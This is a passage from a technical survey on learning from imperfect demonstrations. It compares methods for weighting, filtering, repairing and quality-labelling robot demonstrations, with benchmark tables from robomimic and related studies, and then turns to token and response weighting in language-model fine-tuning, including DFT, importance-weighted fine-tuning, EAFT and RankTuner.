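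The method needs an expert majority because it uses a half-and-half blend. By the same formula, a blend with 70% non-expert data would work for any expert share above 30%. Tangkaratt and colleagues chose 50% because they didn't want guessed labels to have more influence than the learner's data, whose source is known.

The RIL-Co experiments used four simulated control tasks, with non-expert data from five weaker versions of the expert. Weaker policies make consistent mistakes, so this is a harder test than random errors. RIL-Co performed best of the methods compared at nominal noise rates of 20% to 40%, roughly matched the best alternatives at lower rates, and tended to trail GAIL on purely expert data. Non-expert data never made up more than 43% of the pool, so the experiments don't show what happens when the majority assumption fails.

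### Repairing actions instead of weighting them

Weighting cannot add a missing action to the data, but other methods change the data itself. Chen, Yong and Sun (2025), in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, try to repair recordings damaged by sensor or control noise. An outlier detector first marks half of the states and half of the actions as clean. Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise step by step, then train on the state-action pairs with both parts marked clean. When only one part of a pair is marked clean, the models use it to restore the other. The method drops pairs with neither part marked clean.

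The tests added random noise to 20% of the states and, independently, to 20% of the actions. For the task in which a robot hand rotates a block, both figures were 40%. The table gives average returns for Walker and success rates for the other tasks.

| Method | Picking | Pushing | Rotating a block | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clone | 44.4% | 68.0% | 45.6% | 4,457 |
| Ensemble of five | 51.4% | 72.3% | 51.0% | 5,171 |
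| BCND | 52.9% | 71.0% | 55.0% | 5,145 |
| Restoration, one policy | 90.5% | 79.6% | 51.7% | 5,066 |
| Restoration, ensemble of five | 91.8% | 82.0% | 55.4% | 6,168 |

BCND did little better than an unweighted ensemble of the same size, and its results varied more between runs on every task. This may be because the noise in the actions averaged zero, so plain cloning already aimed at the right action, and because a weight based on actions can't correct a wrongly recorded state. Restoration did far better than BCND on picking but had almost no advantage on the block task.

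The repair method also makes a majority assumption, that at least half of the data is clean. On picking, success fell from 90.5% to 32.6% when Chen and colleagues marked 40% of the data as clean instead of 50%, and to 3.0% when they marked 30%. About 80% of the data was actually clean in every case, so a violation of the assumption can't explain the drop. The examples marked as clean probably covered too little of the task. Chen and colleagues, however, present the peak at 50% as support for the assumption.

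Restoration also gave no benefit when the noise was uniform, with 72.0% success against 74.8% for plain cloning, because evenly spread noise doesn't produce clear outliers. It also isn't designed to correct demonstrations that are recorded accurately but performed poorly, which is the problem BCND addresses.

*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) addresses poor performance more directly. It writes the cloning loss in a general form that includes BCND as a special case. Its method, Counter-BC, accepts any action within a chosen radius of the demonstrated one and rewards the policy for being confident about one of these actions. If two people in the same state take actions of 0.3 and 0.7, and the radius is 0.4, anything from 0.3 to 0.7 is acceptable for both. The policy can then learn 0.5, and the method doesn't need to determine which person was right. Training takes about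 five times as long as plain cloning.

Counter-BC was tested on demonstrations from real people and from simulated teachers that made different kinds of errors. The table shows how much it improved on two other methods.

| Improvement over | Driving through an intersection | Balancing a pole | Car racing from images | Moving a can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 10% | 39% | 2,370% | 21% |
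| BCND | 9% | 38% | 563% | 11% |

Comparing the rows suggests that BCND was only about 1% better than plain cloning on the first two tasks and 9% better on the can task. The huge percentages for car racing presumably reflect very low scores for the other methods. Sagheb and Losey don't mention an ensemble when they describe their version of BCND. The ensemble accounted for much of BCND's success in the original tests, so the comparison may understate how well BCND performs. BCND sometimes beat Counter-BC when the simulated teacher acted perfectly except for occasional random errors, which is the situation BCND assumes.

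In a further experiment, 20 people used a joystick to teach a robot arm to play air hockey. Over 50 training runs per method, the arm hit the puck significantly more often when trained with Counter-BC than with BCND (p < 0.001) and took less time per hit (p < 0.05).

Counter-BC works best when all the demonstrators are trying to do the same thing. If some pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, it will probably learn only one of the routes. If the radius is too large, the policy becomes too simple for the task and can do worse than plain behavior cloning. Counter-BC also cannot detect a mistake that every demonstrator makes, because repeating that mistake is a simple policy that fits all the demonstrations.

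## Filtering or weighting robot demonstrations from human operators

Most of the experiments so far used computer-generated bad data, such as random actions or the output of half-trained policies. Much real robot data, however, comes from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while a computer records its observations and movements. Operators differ in skill, and an inexperienced one may complete the task but take twice as long.

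### Six operators and three labels

The standard test data of this kind come from robomimic, a benchmark built from recordings of people controlling simulated robot arms. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues introduced it in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021). Six operators each gave 50 demonstrations per task. The researchers labelled the two experienced operators Better, the two adequate ones Okay and the two inexperienced ones Worse. Each demonstration takes its operator's label, so even a Worse operator's best attempt counts as Worse.

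Two of the tasks are Can, in which the robot moves a drink can from one bin to another, and Square, in which it fits a square nut over a rod. The table gives success rates for a plain cloned policy and for one with a memory of recent steps.

| Training data | Number | Square, plain | Square, memory | Can, plain | Can, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 100 | 22.0% | 39.3% | 56.7% | 92.0% |
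| Okay | 100 | 27.3% | 45.3% | 72.0% | 95.3% |
| Better | 100 | 58.7% | 66.0% | 83.3% | 99.3% |
| Worse and Better | 200 | 46.7% | 73.3% | 76.0% | 100% |
| Okay and Better | 200 | 56.7% | 74.0% | 90.7% | 100% |
| One experienced operator | 200 | 78.7% | 84.0% | 95.3% | 100% |

Adding the Worse demonstrations to the Better ones lowered the plain policy's success on Square from 58.7% to 46.7% but raised the success of the policy with memory from 66.0% to 73.3%. Because the effect depended on the policy, no score based on the recordings alone can determine whether to discard them.

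### What a Worse demonstration is worth

Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, measured the gap between the Better and Worse operators in demonstrations. Their data multiple is the number of demonstrations one group needs to match the success rate that another group's demonstrations produce, divided by the number the other group needs. To estimate it on Square, they trained 768 policies with memory on 12 to 100 demonstrations each. They then fitted parallel lines to the log-odds of success against the logarithm of the number of demonstrations, which gives

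$$\ln(\text{data multiple})=\frac{\text{mean log-odds with Better data}-\text{mean log-odds with Worse data}}{\text{slope of the lines}}.$$

With a slope of 1, for example, a gap of 0.44 in the log-odds means a multiple of e^0.44, or about 1.55.

They also measured a multiple of 1.55 on Square within robomimic's time limit of 25 seconds (95% interval 1.39 to 1.73), so about 62 Worse demonstrations are as useful for training as 40 Better ones. Worse demonstrations also take 1.93 times as long to record, so replacing Better operators with Worse ones saves money only if the Worse operators earn less than about a third as much per hour (1/(1.55 × 1.93)).

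Much of the gap on Square arises because policies trained on Worse data are slower. When Guo and colleagues extended the time limit to 100 seconds, the multiple fell to 1.11. With 100 demonstrations, the success rate rose from 35% to 52% for policies trained on Worse data, but only from 55% to 57% for those trained on Better data. On Can, the multiple fell only from 1.88 to 1.61, so most of the difference there has some other cause.

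The most important result for weighting concerns mixtures. If a Worse demonstration were always worth 1/1.55, or 0.65, of a Better one, a half-and-half set would need

$$\frac{1}{0.5+0.5/1.55}=1.22$$

times as many demonstrations as an all-Better set. It actually needed 13% more than that (interval 6% to 21%), or about 1.38 times as many. The excess stayed between 13% and 14% at every time limit from 20 to 200 seconds. On Can it was 9%.

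The table converts these multiples into the number of Better demonstrations that would do the same work as 100 demonstrations from each set.

| Set of 100 on Square | 25-second limit | 100-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| All Better | 100 | 100 |
| Half and half, predicted | 82 | 95 |
| Half and half, measured | 73 | 84 |
| All Worse | 65 | 90 |

With the longer limit, the mixture is less valuable than the Worse demonstrations alone. This matches the success rates with 100 demonstrations, which were 47% for policies trained on the half-and-half mixture and 52% for policies trained only on Worse demonstrations.

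### Why one fixed weight falls short

The worth of a demonstration can depend on what else is in the training set, which a fixed weight ignores. On Square, with success measured within 25 seconds, a Worse demonstration was worth 0.65 of a Better one in an all-Worse set. When Guo and colleagues added 40 Worse demonstrations to 40 Better ones, the gain equalled that from 18.4 more Better demonstrations, so each Worse one was worth 0.46 of a Better one. At 100 seconds, the values were 0.90 and about 0.67. Adding Worse demonstrations to an equal number of Better ones raised success at all four sizes they tested, so discarding the Worse data would also have been a mistake.

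One experiment by Guo and colleagues also tests reweighting. Robomimic's standard training samples steps uniformly, so longer demonstrations count for more. In a set with equal numbers of Better and Worse demonstrations, the Worse ones supplied 66% of the training sequences. Guo and colleagues retrained the policies with every demonstration counting equally, which roughly halves the weight of a Worse step relative to a Better one. The excess was 14%, compared with 15% under the standard method. The interval for the change runs from −12% to +12%, so a moderate benefit is still possible, and they did not test stronger weights.

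Pooling lowered performance even within the Better group. With 40 demonstrations, policies trained on one Better operator did better than policies trained on both. The difference in log-odds was 0.60, enough to raise a success rate from 40% to 55%. Guo and colleagues suggest that operators who move at different speeds give the policy conflicting actions for the same observation. Weighting by skill can't resolve that conflict when both operators are skilled. For example, *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), a survey, describes a method by Beliaev and colleagues that weights demonstrations by each operator's estimated expertise, which would give two equally expert operators equal weights.

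These measurements come from four operators and two simulated tasks. They don't rule out weights that vary from step to step or are recalculated whenever the training set changes.

### Scoring a demonstration by its effect on the policy

*Quality over Quantity* scores samples using the influence functions from the section on ranked demonstrations, so the scores depend on the policy and the data it trained on. Its method, QoQ, gives higher scores to samples whose extra weight would make the policy better at predicting a few successful validation demonstrations.

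QoQ simplifies the influence formula by leaving out the matrix of second derivatives and scaling every gradient to length 1. Writing g for the scaled gradient of the log-probability of an action, the score of a training step is

$$\text{score}(s,a)=\max_{(s',a')\,\text{in validation set}} g(s',a')\cdot g(s,a).$$

The product is 1 if learning from the training step would change the policy in exactly the same direction as learning from the validation step, and −1 if it would change the policy in the opposite direction. QoQ takes the maximum over validation steps because a training step that shows reaching needs to agree only with validation steps that also show reaching. If it scores 0.9 against a validation step that shows reaching and −0.3 against one that shows grasping, the average is 0.3 but the maximum is 0.9. The maximum leaves out any harm the training step would do elsewhere, but it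 worked better than the average in the researchers' tests on a real robot.

QoQ then averages the scores over each trajectory and keeps the highest-scoring trajectories whole. Choosing single steps gave too many near-identical grasps and too few reaching movements.

The main tests used pools of data that mixed successes with failures. In simulation, the pool had 100 recordings of placing a can in the right bin and 100 failures. On a real robot, it had 60 successful attempts at grasping a banana and 40 failed ones. Each validation set had ten successful demonstrations. The baselines selected data by how closely its features resembled those of the validation set.

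| Measure | Can, simulated | Banana, real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Steps from successes, whole pool | 55.4% | 58.7% |
| Steps from successes, best baseline | 67.8% | 67.3% |
| Steps from successes, QoQ | 99.4% | 83.6% |
| Policy success, best baseline | 76.0% | 56.7% |
| Policy success, QoQ | 99.2% | 86.7% |

The setup of these tests helped QoQ. It kept exactly as many trajectories as there were successes, a number that users often won't know. For the can task, the researchers also removed the reaching phase from QoQ's validation set because successes and failures shared it. The baselines kept that phase because they performed poorly without it. More importantly, telling a success from a failure is easier than telling a skilled success from a clumsy one, so these results don't show how well QoQ would separate robomimic's Better and Worse operators.

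Another test used a pool with no failed demonstrations, so QoQ was selecting for relevance rather than skill. The pool had 80 demonstrations of picking up and placing a peach, a mango, a snack or gum, and the validation set showed the same task with a banana. A policy trained on the 40 highest-scoring demonstrations succeeded with the banana 93.3% of the time.

*CUPID* measures each demonstration's influence on success in actual runs. It estimates how the demonstration affected the probability of every action the robot took, then adds up these effects, counting them as positive in successful runs and negative in failed ones. In one real-robot test, two thirds of the demonstrations slid a recycling bin under a shelf, and the rest picked it up and placed it there. The researchers then changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin so that sliding no longer worked. The original policy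 always slid the bin and never succeeded. A policy trained on the data CUPID selected succeeded in 84% to 88% of runs.

Keeping high-quality demonstrations would not have fixed that problem. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, score demonstrations by

$$\text{mutual information}=\text{variety of actions overall}-\text{unpredictability of actions in a given state},$$

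with both terms measured as entropy. Their method, DemInf, therefore favours operators who respond consistently to what they see. In the recycling-bin test, it rated the pick-and-place demonstrations as worse because they varied more, and the policy kept sliding.

DemInf needs neither labels nor test runs. Filtering with it beat training on all the data by more than 10% on robomimic's Can task with camera images as input. But on a real task of putting a pen in a cup, training on all the data worked slightly better than training on the half that DemInf kept, even though half of the demonstrations contained deliberate mistakes. Training on DemInf's half still worked much better than training on a random half. Like QoQ, DemInf scores whole trajectories. A filter on single steps might delete the grasps, because the exact moment to close a gripper is hard to predict.

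The benefit of filtering also depends on the task. In CUPID's tests, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough for Lift, a simple robomimic task, while removing almost any demonstration hurt performance on Square. The Square result depends partly on how the method chooses demonstrations. In *TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), training on half of the Square data beat training on all of it. TUCO starts from the same kind of influence scores, but as it builds the set, it gives priority to demonstrations whose effects differ from those of demonstrations already chosen. This partly addresses the problem with fixed weights, since a demonstration's value now depends on the rest of the selection.

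Zhu and colleagues designed TUCO mainly to choose simulated demonstrations for training real robots. Each of three tasks had ten real demonstrations and a pool of 1,200 simulated ones.

| Training data | Average success over three tasks |
|---|---|
| Real demonstrations only | 16.7% |
| Real and all simulated | 25.8% |
| Real and 600 random simulated | 25.8% |
| Real and 600 chosen by CUPID | 73.3% |
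| Real and 600 chosen by TUCO | 85.8% |

A random half did no better than the full pool, so the gain came from which demonstrations the methods kept.

### Filter or weight?

QoQ, CUPID, DemInf and TUCO all discard the demonstrations they don't select. Another option is to keep every demonstration and turn its score into a weight. Suppose a pool has 100 good and 100 bad demonstrations, and a score labels each one correctly 80% of the time. Filtering keeps the 100 demonstrations labeled good, of which 80 are good and 20 are bad. Calibrated weighting keeps all 200 and weights each by the probability that it is good, which is 0.8 for those labeled good and 0.2 for those labeled bad.

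| Treatment | Total weight on good | Total weight on bad | Bad share | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything equally | 100 | 100 | 50% | 200 |
| Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 | 68 | 32 | 32% | 147 |
| Filtering | 80 | 20 | 20% | 100 |

The weights sum to 100 and their squares sum to 100 × 0.64 + 100 × 0.04 = 68, so the effective sample size is 100²/68, or about 147. Weighting uses more of the data than filtering but also includes more of the bad behaviour.

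A simple model shows when each is better. Suppose each demonstration supplies one action in some state. Bad actions differ from good ones by an average of δ, whatever the score, and actions within each group scatter around their average with standard deviation σ. The expected squared error of the weighted average action is then

$$(\text{bad share}\times\delta)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{\text{effective sample size}}.$$

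In this example, filtering has the smaller error if δ is more than about 0.23σ. With only ten good and ten bad demonstrations, δ must exceed 0.72σ. Filtering is therefore better for large pools whose bad demonstrations share a consistent fault, while weighting is better when data are scarce or bad actions differ little from good ones.

The 32% is consistent with the first section, where correct confidences recovered the good demonstrators' behaviour exactly. With these weights, demonstrations scored as good get 80% of the total weight, the same as their share among the good demonstrations. The remaining bad weight does harm only through faults that the score misses, since it otherwise falls on behaviour that looks just like good behaviour. If the score reflects every difference that matters, filtering does worse than weighting because it removes good demonstrations that look bad, such as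 slow, careful approaches to an awkwardly placed object.

Weighting also needs scores that are correct probabilities, while filtering needs only a good ranking and a sensible cut-off. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations with Self-Supervision for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) shows what can happen when weights are not correct probabilities. Wu, Liu and colleagues scored segments of imperfect data from 0 to 1 by their similarity to expert demonstrations, discarded those below a threshold and used the remaining scores as weights. The table gives their results on a simulated cube-stacking task.

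| Threshold | Segments kept | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (weights only) | 180,000 | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 57,000 | 21.6% |
| 0.7 | 35,000 | 43.8% |
| 0.8 | 16,000 | 66.4% |
| 0.9 | 8,800 | 88.0% |
| 0.95 | 3,200 | 84.4% |
| 0.99 | 300 | 83.6% |

A version that used the imperfect data only for pretraining, not for cloning, succeeded 84.0% of the time, far more often than weighting without a threshold. At the best threshold, the remaining weights ranged only from 0.9 to 1, which is almost the same as hard filtering. These results are strong evidence against using raw similarity scores as weights, but little evidence about calibrated weights, since a similarity of 0.5 doesn't mean a 50% chance of being good. The imperfect data in this test also came from trained agents, not people. On a real robot, with 30 successful and 70 failed human demonstrations per task, the method averaged 45% success over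 five tasks, compared with 39% for the same type of policy without the failed data.

*What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (2026) provides the most direct comparison on human demonstrations. It tests filtering, weighting and giving the policy a quality label on three large robot models. For each model, every method used the same data and training budget. The best method depended on the model and on how the researchers defined quality. Filtering worked better on average with labels for short chunks of actions than with labels for whole episodes, but whole-episode labels sometimes worked better. In adversarial imitation, SAIL's hard and soft weights performed about equally well.

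### Choosing how much to keep

Filtering requires a decision about how many demonstrations to keep. Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Best*, describe the trade-off with an approximate formula for the error after keeping k demonstrations of T steps each:

$$\text{error}(k)\approx\text{disagreement among the kept actions}+\frac{\text{constant}\times\text{policy complexity}}{k\,T}.$$

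Removing the least consistent demonstrations lowers the first term and raises the second. Removing more helps as long as the first term falls faster than the second rises. The formula assumes that the remaining demonstrations still cover the task.

Kulkarni and colleagues rank demonstrations by how smoothly the robot moves, since skilled human movements tend to be smooth. On Transport, a two-armed robomimic task, training on the 50 smoothest of 300 demonstrations gave 16% higher success than training on the full set. They also used smoothness to set soft weights for whole groups of data, and these closely matched the weights learned by another method. That test did not compare the policies the weights would produce.

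A later audit, *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success* (2026), used four measures, including both from Kulkarni and colleagues, to filter machine-generated recordings of the Can task, and trained policies with ten seeds per condition. None of the measures recovered the useful signal in the data. The audit's firm conclusion covers only one measure, which compares each movement with a smoothed version of itself. Smoothness may still help distinguish experienced from inexperienced operators when everyone completes the task.

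A measure that identifies bad demonstrations well does not necessarily improve the policy. In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026), two measures that detected faults equally well led to policies of very different quality. Similarly, in QoQ's results for the can task, the baseline that kept the most steps from successes did not produce the best baseline policy. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026) therefore recommends judging a measure by the policy it produces. It also recommends cutting all recordings to the same length before scoring them, because bad demonstrations are often longer and a measure may detect only that difference. Mistaking length for quality would be easy on robomimic's Square task, where Worse demonstrations last nearly twice as long as Better ones.

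### Giving the policy a quality label

A third option, used by the robot model π0.7, is to keep all the data, give the policy a quality label as an extra input and set that label to high at run time. If the policy were a table with a separate entry for every state and label, this would be the same as filtering, since only data labeled high would affect the entries in use. In the 80% example, a fifth of the data labeled high would still be bad. But a neural network shares most of its parameters between labels, so it can learn from poor demonstrations what objects look like and how the arm moves without copying the poor actions.

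*Learning from Mixed-Quality Deployment Experience for Robot Manipulation* (2026) labels data quality without human ratings. Its method, PACL, uses task outcomes to train a second network to predict how well each chunk of actions will turn out. It converts these predictions into quality labels, with a blank label for uncertain cases, and trains the policy on the entire labeled dataset. At run time, the policy proposes several chunks under the high-quality label, and the second network helps choose among them.

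π*0.6 (2025) is a robot model that takes a label for better-than-expected actions. Some earlier systems exaggerated the effect of such a label at run time to get better behaviour, but this can push the robot towards extreme, aggressive movements. The model's developers avoid relying on this method and instead adjust how good an action must be to get the label.

In the three-model comparison, conditioning worked better on average with labels for whole episodes than with labels for short chunks, the opposite of the result for filtering. A team that switches from filtering to conditioning may therefore need to relabel its data.

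## Weighting the training examples of language models

Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing language model on example prompts and responses. It is behavioral cloning in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, so a 500-token response is a demonstration of 500 steps. The environment is simple because each action only adds a token to the text.

The problem of compounding errors also carries over to language models. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* that the model always continues from the recorded text during training, so it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

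The weighted loss for one response is

$$-\sum_t w_t\log\pi(y_t\mid \text{prompt},\,y_{<t}),$$

where y_t is the recorded token at position t and y_{<t} is the response up to that point. Response weights, which are the same for every token in a response, usually come from outside the model. Token weights mostly come from the model's own probabilities, and the two can measure very different things.

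### Weighting whole responses

The crudest way to score a response is by its source. OpenChat, an open chat model from 2023, gave conversations with GPT-4 more weight than conversations with the weaker GPT-3.5. Like robomimic's operator labels, weighting by source ranks a strong source's worst answer above a weak source's best. A judge, often another language model, can grade each response separately, though developers often use the grades only to decide which responses to keep. For one experiment in *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), Wu, Zhou and colleagues took 10,000 prompts from a dataset of AI-graded responses and kept the best-graded response to each.

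Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, give a reason why filtering works. Let p_model and p_source be the probabilities that the model in training and the source of the data give to a response. The model's expected reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\!\left[\frac{p_{\text{model}}}{p_{\text{source}}}\times\text{reward}\right].$$

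Any positive number x is at least 1 + log x. Applying this to the ratio gives

$$\text{expected reward}\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[\text{reward}\times\log p_{\text{model}}]+\text{constant}.$$

If the reward is 1 for responses that pass the filter and 0 for the rest, plain fine-tuning on the filtered data maximises the right-hand side, up to constants. Filtered fine-tuning therefore raises a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective. The bound is tight only while the model matches the source, and it loosens as training moves the model away. When the ratio x is 5, 1 + log x is only 2.6, and when x is 0.1, it is −1.3.

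Because the bound is loose, cloning successes can produce a suboptimal policy. For example, consider a machine with two levers, where each payout is worth 1. The left lever pays out half of the time and the right lever always does. Pulling levers at random produces twice as many successes on the right as on the left. A policy cloned from those successes pulls right two thirds of the time and earns 5/6 on average, although always pulling right would earn 1.

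Qin and Springenberg's remedy, importance-weighted fine-tuning, gives each response the weight

$$w=\frac{\text{probability under a recent copy of the model}}{\text{probability under the source}}.$$

Dividing by the source's probability removes the effect of how often the source chose each action, leaving only the success rates. Suppose the source pulls left 80% of the time and two thirds of the successes are left pulls. BCND, which weights by the learner's probability alone, would drift towards always pulling left. With the division, if each round trains to completion, the odds of pulling left fall from 4 to 1 at the source to 2 to 1, then 1 to 1, then 1 to 2, and keep halving.

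That result depends on knowing the source's probabilities, which Qin and Springenberg didn't know in their language-model test. The data were 1,000 reasoning traces generated by other models, selected for quality and diversity from a pool that began with 59,000 questions. As a stand-in for the source, they used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model they were about to fine-tune. The weight then measures how much more likely a response has become since training began, which gives no information about how often similar responses fail.

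The table compares their model with s1.1, a plain fine-tune of the same starting model on the same traces. AIME is a mathematics competition, MATH500 is a set of competition-style problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning (s1.1) | 56.7% | 94.4% | 60.6% |
| The same, forced to think longer | 56.7% | 95.4% | 63.6% |
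| Importance weights per response | 66.7% | 94.8% | 64.1% |
| Importance weights per token | 63.3% | 95.2% | 60.6% |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the ten-point lead is three problems. Qin and Springenberg's model card lists 53.3% for their model and 60.0% for s1.1 on half of the 2025 competition, a deficit of one problem out of 15. These results are compatible with a small benefit or none.

Their tests on simulated robots are more informative, because the recorded returns are real quality scores. A trajectory that passes more quality thresholds enters the training data more often, which amounts to a larger weight. On three locomotion datasets of mixed skill, fine-tuning on the filtered data averaged 57.6, quality weights raised this to 63.5, and adding importance weights raised it to 67.2. On expert data, all three versions scored about 104, since the trajectories varied little in quality.

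### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues start from the same link with reinforcement learning but arrive at a weight for each token. They rewrite the gradient of plain fine-tuning as an average over responses that the model itself would generate:

$$-\nabla\log\pi(y^*)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi(y)}\times(-\nabla\log\pi(y))\right],$$

where y* is the recorded response and the indicator **1** is 1 if the model reproduces it exactly and 0 otherwise. This has the form of a policy gradient, a standard reinforcement learning update, whose reward is the indicator divided by the response's probability. They blame the division for fine-tuning's weak generalisation, because it greatly inflates the reward for responses the model finds unlikely. Multiplying by π(y*) cancels it.

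Taken literally, this would weight each response by its total probability. But a 500-token response in which every token has probability 0.9 has a total probability of about 10⁻²³. Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) therefore makes the correction token by token:

$$w_t=\pi(y_t\mid\text{prompt},\,y_{<t}),$$

with w held constant while computing the gradient. It is BCND's weight, recalculated at every training step instead of once per round.

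Without the weight, training raises the target token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into the token's probability p, in proportion to 1 − p. The weight changes this factor to p(1 − p).

| Probability of the recorded token | Pull without the weight | Pull with the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

In plain fine-tuning, the model learns most from the tokens to which it assigns the lowest probability. With DFT, it learns most from tokens with a probability of 0.5, and it learns as little from a token with a probability of 0.01 as from one it already predicts almost with certainty.

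In their main experiments, Wu, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, with 16 sampled answers per problem.

| Model | Before | Plain fine-tuning | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.2% | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 6.3% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6% | 9.8% | 18.2% |
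| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9% | 18.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 37.2% |

DFT's lead over plain fine-tuning was largest for the two models already best at mathematics. On Olympiad problems, plain fine-tuning lowered the smaller Qwen model's accuracy from 15.9% to 12.6%, while DFT raised it to 27.1%. Weighting whole responses by their probability left that model's average at 15.8%, so the gain came from weighting each token separately.

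DFT does worse when the training data contain facts the model hasn't learned. On Natural Questions, a set of factual queries answered from Wikipedia, plain fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. Wu, Zhou and colleagues explain that DFT reinforces what the model already predicts. Results on code are mixed. In their tests, DFT beat plain fine-tuning on average with all three models. But *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that DFT did worse with two of three models. On Qwen3-4B-Base, it scored 40.0%, compared with 45.7% for plain fine-tuning.

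### Sharpening

The division by π(y) that DFT removes isn't simply a defect. It is what makes plain cloning reproduce the frequencies in the data. Multiplying the gradient of log p by p gives the gradient of p itself, so DFT effectively maximises probabilities where plain fine-tuning maximises their logarithms. Let d(v) be how often token v follows in a given context. The two methods then maximise

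$$\text{plain: }\sum_v d(v)\log p(v)\qquad\qquad\text{DFT: }\sum_v d(v)\,p(v).$$

The plain objective is highest when p equals d, whereas DFT's is highest when all the probability is on the most common token. For example, if the next word is "so" 60% of the time and "thus" 40% of the time, a model that matches these frequencies scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on DFT's objective, while a model that always writes "so" scores 0.6.

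Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning*, reach the same conclusion step by step. If every training step reached its optimum, the model after k steps would be

$$p_k(v)\;\propto\;p_0(v)\times d(v)^k,$$

where p₀ is the model before fine-tuning. This is BCND's power formula with a pretrained starting point. Real steps are far smaller, so a single pass through the data stops well short of the limit, but their measurements show DFT's entropy falling quickly and its top choices approaching certainty.

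Sharpening improves a model's answers on average but makes them less varied. Hu and colleagues sampled eight answers per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Before fine-tuning, at least one of the eight was right on 61.1% of problems. Plain fine-tuning lowered this to 57.5% and DFT to 49.8%, although DFT had the best average accuracy of the three models.

Sharpening may also explain part of DFT's original success. Wu, Zhou and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so a model with spread-out probabilities often picks a poor token. Hu and colleagues sampled at 0.7 and excluded the least likely tokens, which concentrates any model's probabilities on its likelier tokens without further training. Under those settings, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 33.7% before fine-tuning, 33.9% after plain fine-tuning and 35.9% after DFT. DFT's lead over plain fine-tuning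 was therefore 2 points, compared with 13.5 in the original tests. Temperature may not account for the whole drop, because Hu and colleagues also trained on a tenth as many examples and used a different answer format. On Qwen3-8B-Base, DFT led plain fine-tuning by 5.7 points but scored slightly below the model it started from.

### An error or a lesson

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.97 and "Canberra" and "Perth" 0.01 each. Training on "Canberra" would correct the model, while training on "Perth" would replace one mistake with another, but DFT gives both tokens a weight of 0.01. More generally, as Li, He and colleagues note, a low-probability token may be noise or the new information that fine-tuning is meant to supply.

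Unlikely tokens can be the more valuable ones to train on. In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical exam questions. Accuracy was 35.7% when they used only the half of the tokens to which the original model gave the lowest probabilities, 30.6% with the most likely half, and 33.4% with all the tokens. But weighting every token by its original probability, which favors likely tokens, gave 35.8%, so the least likely tokens weren't simply better to learn from.

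One response is to use the model's uncertainty as well as its probability for the recorded token. Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning (EAFT) weights each position by the entropy of the model's leading candidates, scaled to between 0 and 1. If 100 equally likely tokens give a weight of 1, the position in the Sydney example gets about 0.04. A recorded token with probability 0.01 would get a weight of 1 if the model had spread its probability evenly over 100 tokens. EAFT gives little weight to positions where the model puts most of its probability on a different token, which keeps it from learning errors such as "Perth" but also corrections such as "Canberra".

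RankTuner makes the opposite choice. Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, compare the recorded token's rank among the model's candidates with the rank to expect if the model's own probabilities were right:

$$w=2^{\,f(\text{expected rank})-f(\text{rank})},\qquad f(x)=\frac{1}{\log_2(x+1)}.$$

In the Sydney example, the expected rank is 1.06, and if "Canberra" ranks second, its weight is about 1.26. Where the expected rank is 20, a token ranked twentieth gets a weight of 1 and a token ranked first gets 0.59. RankTuner puts more weight on confident mistakes and less on lucky guesses, although no token can get more than four times the weight of another. EAFT would lower the weight of "Canberra" and RankTuner would raise it. Each would treat "Perth" much as it treats "Canberra", because neither method uses any information about Australia beyond the model's own.

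Yu and colleagues tested sensitivity to errors by inserting noise tokens into responses and measuring how many fell in the top tenth of tokens by each importance score. The top tenth contained 26% of the noise tokens under RankTuner, 55% under entropy alone and 40% under probability alone. (The probability score presumably favoured unlikely tokens, the reverse of DFT.) A random tenth would contain about 10%, so even RankTuner selected noise more often than chance.

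### Freezing the source of the weights

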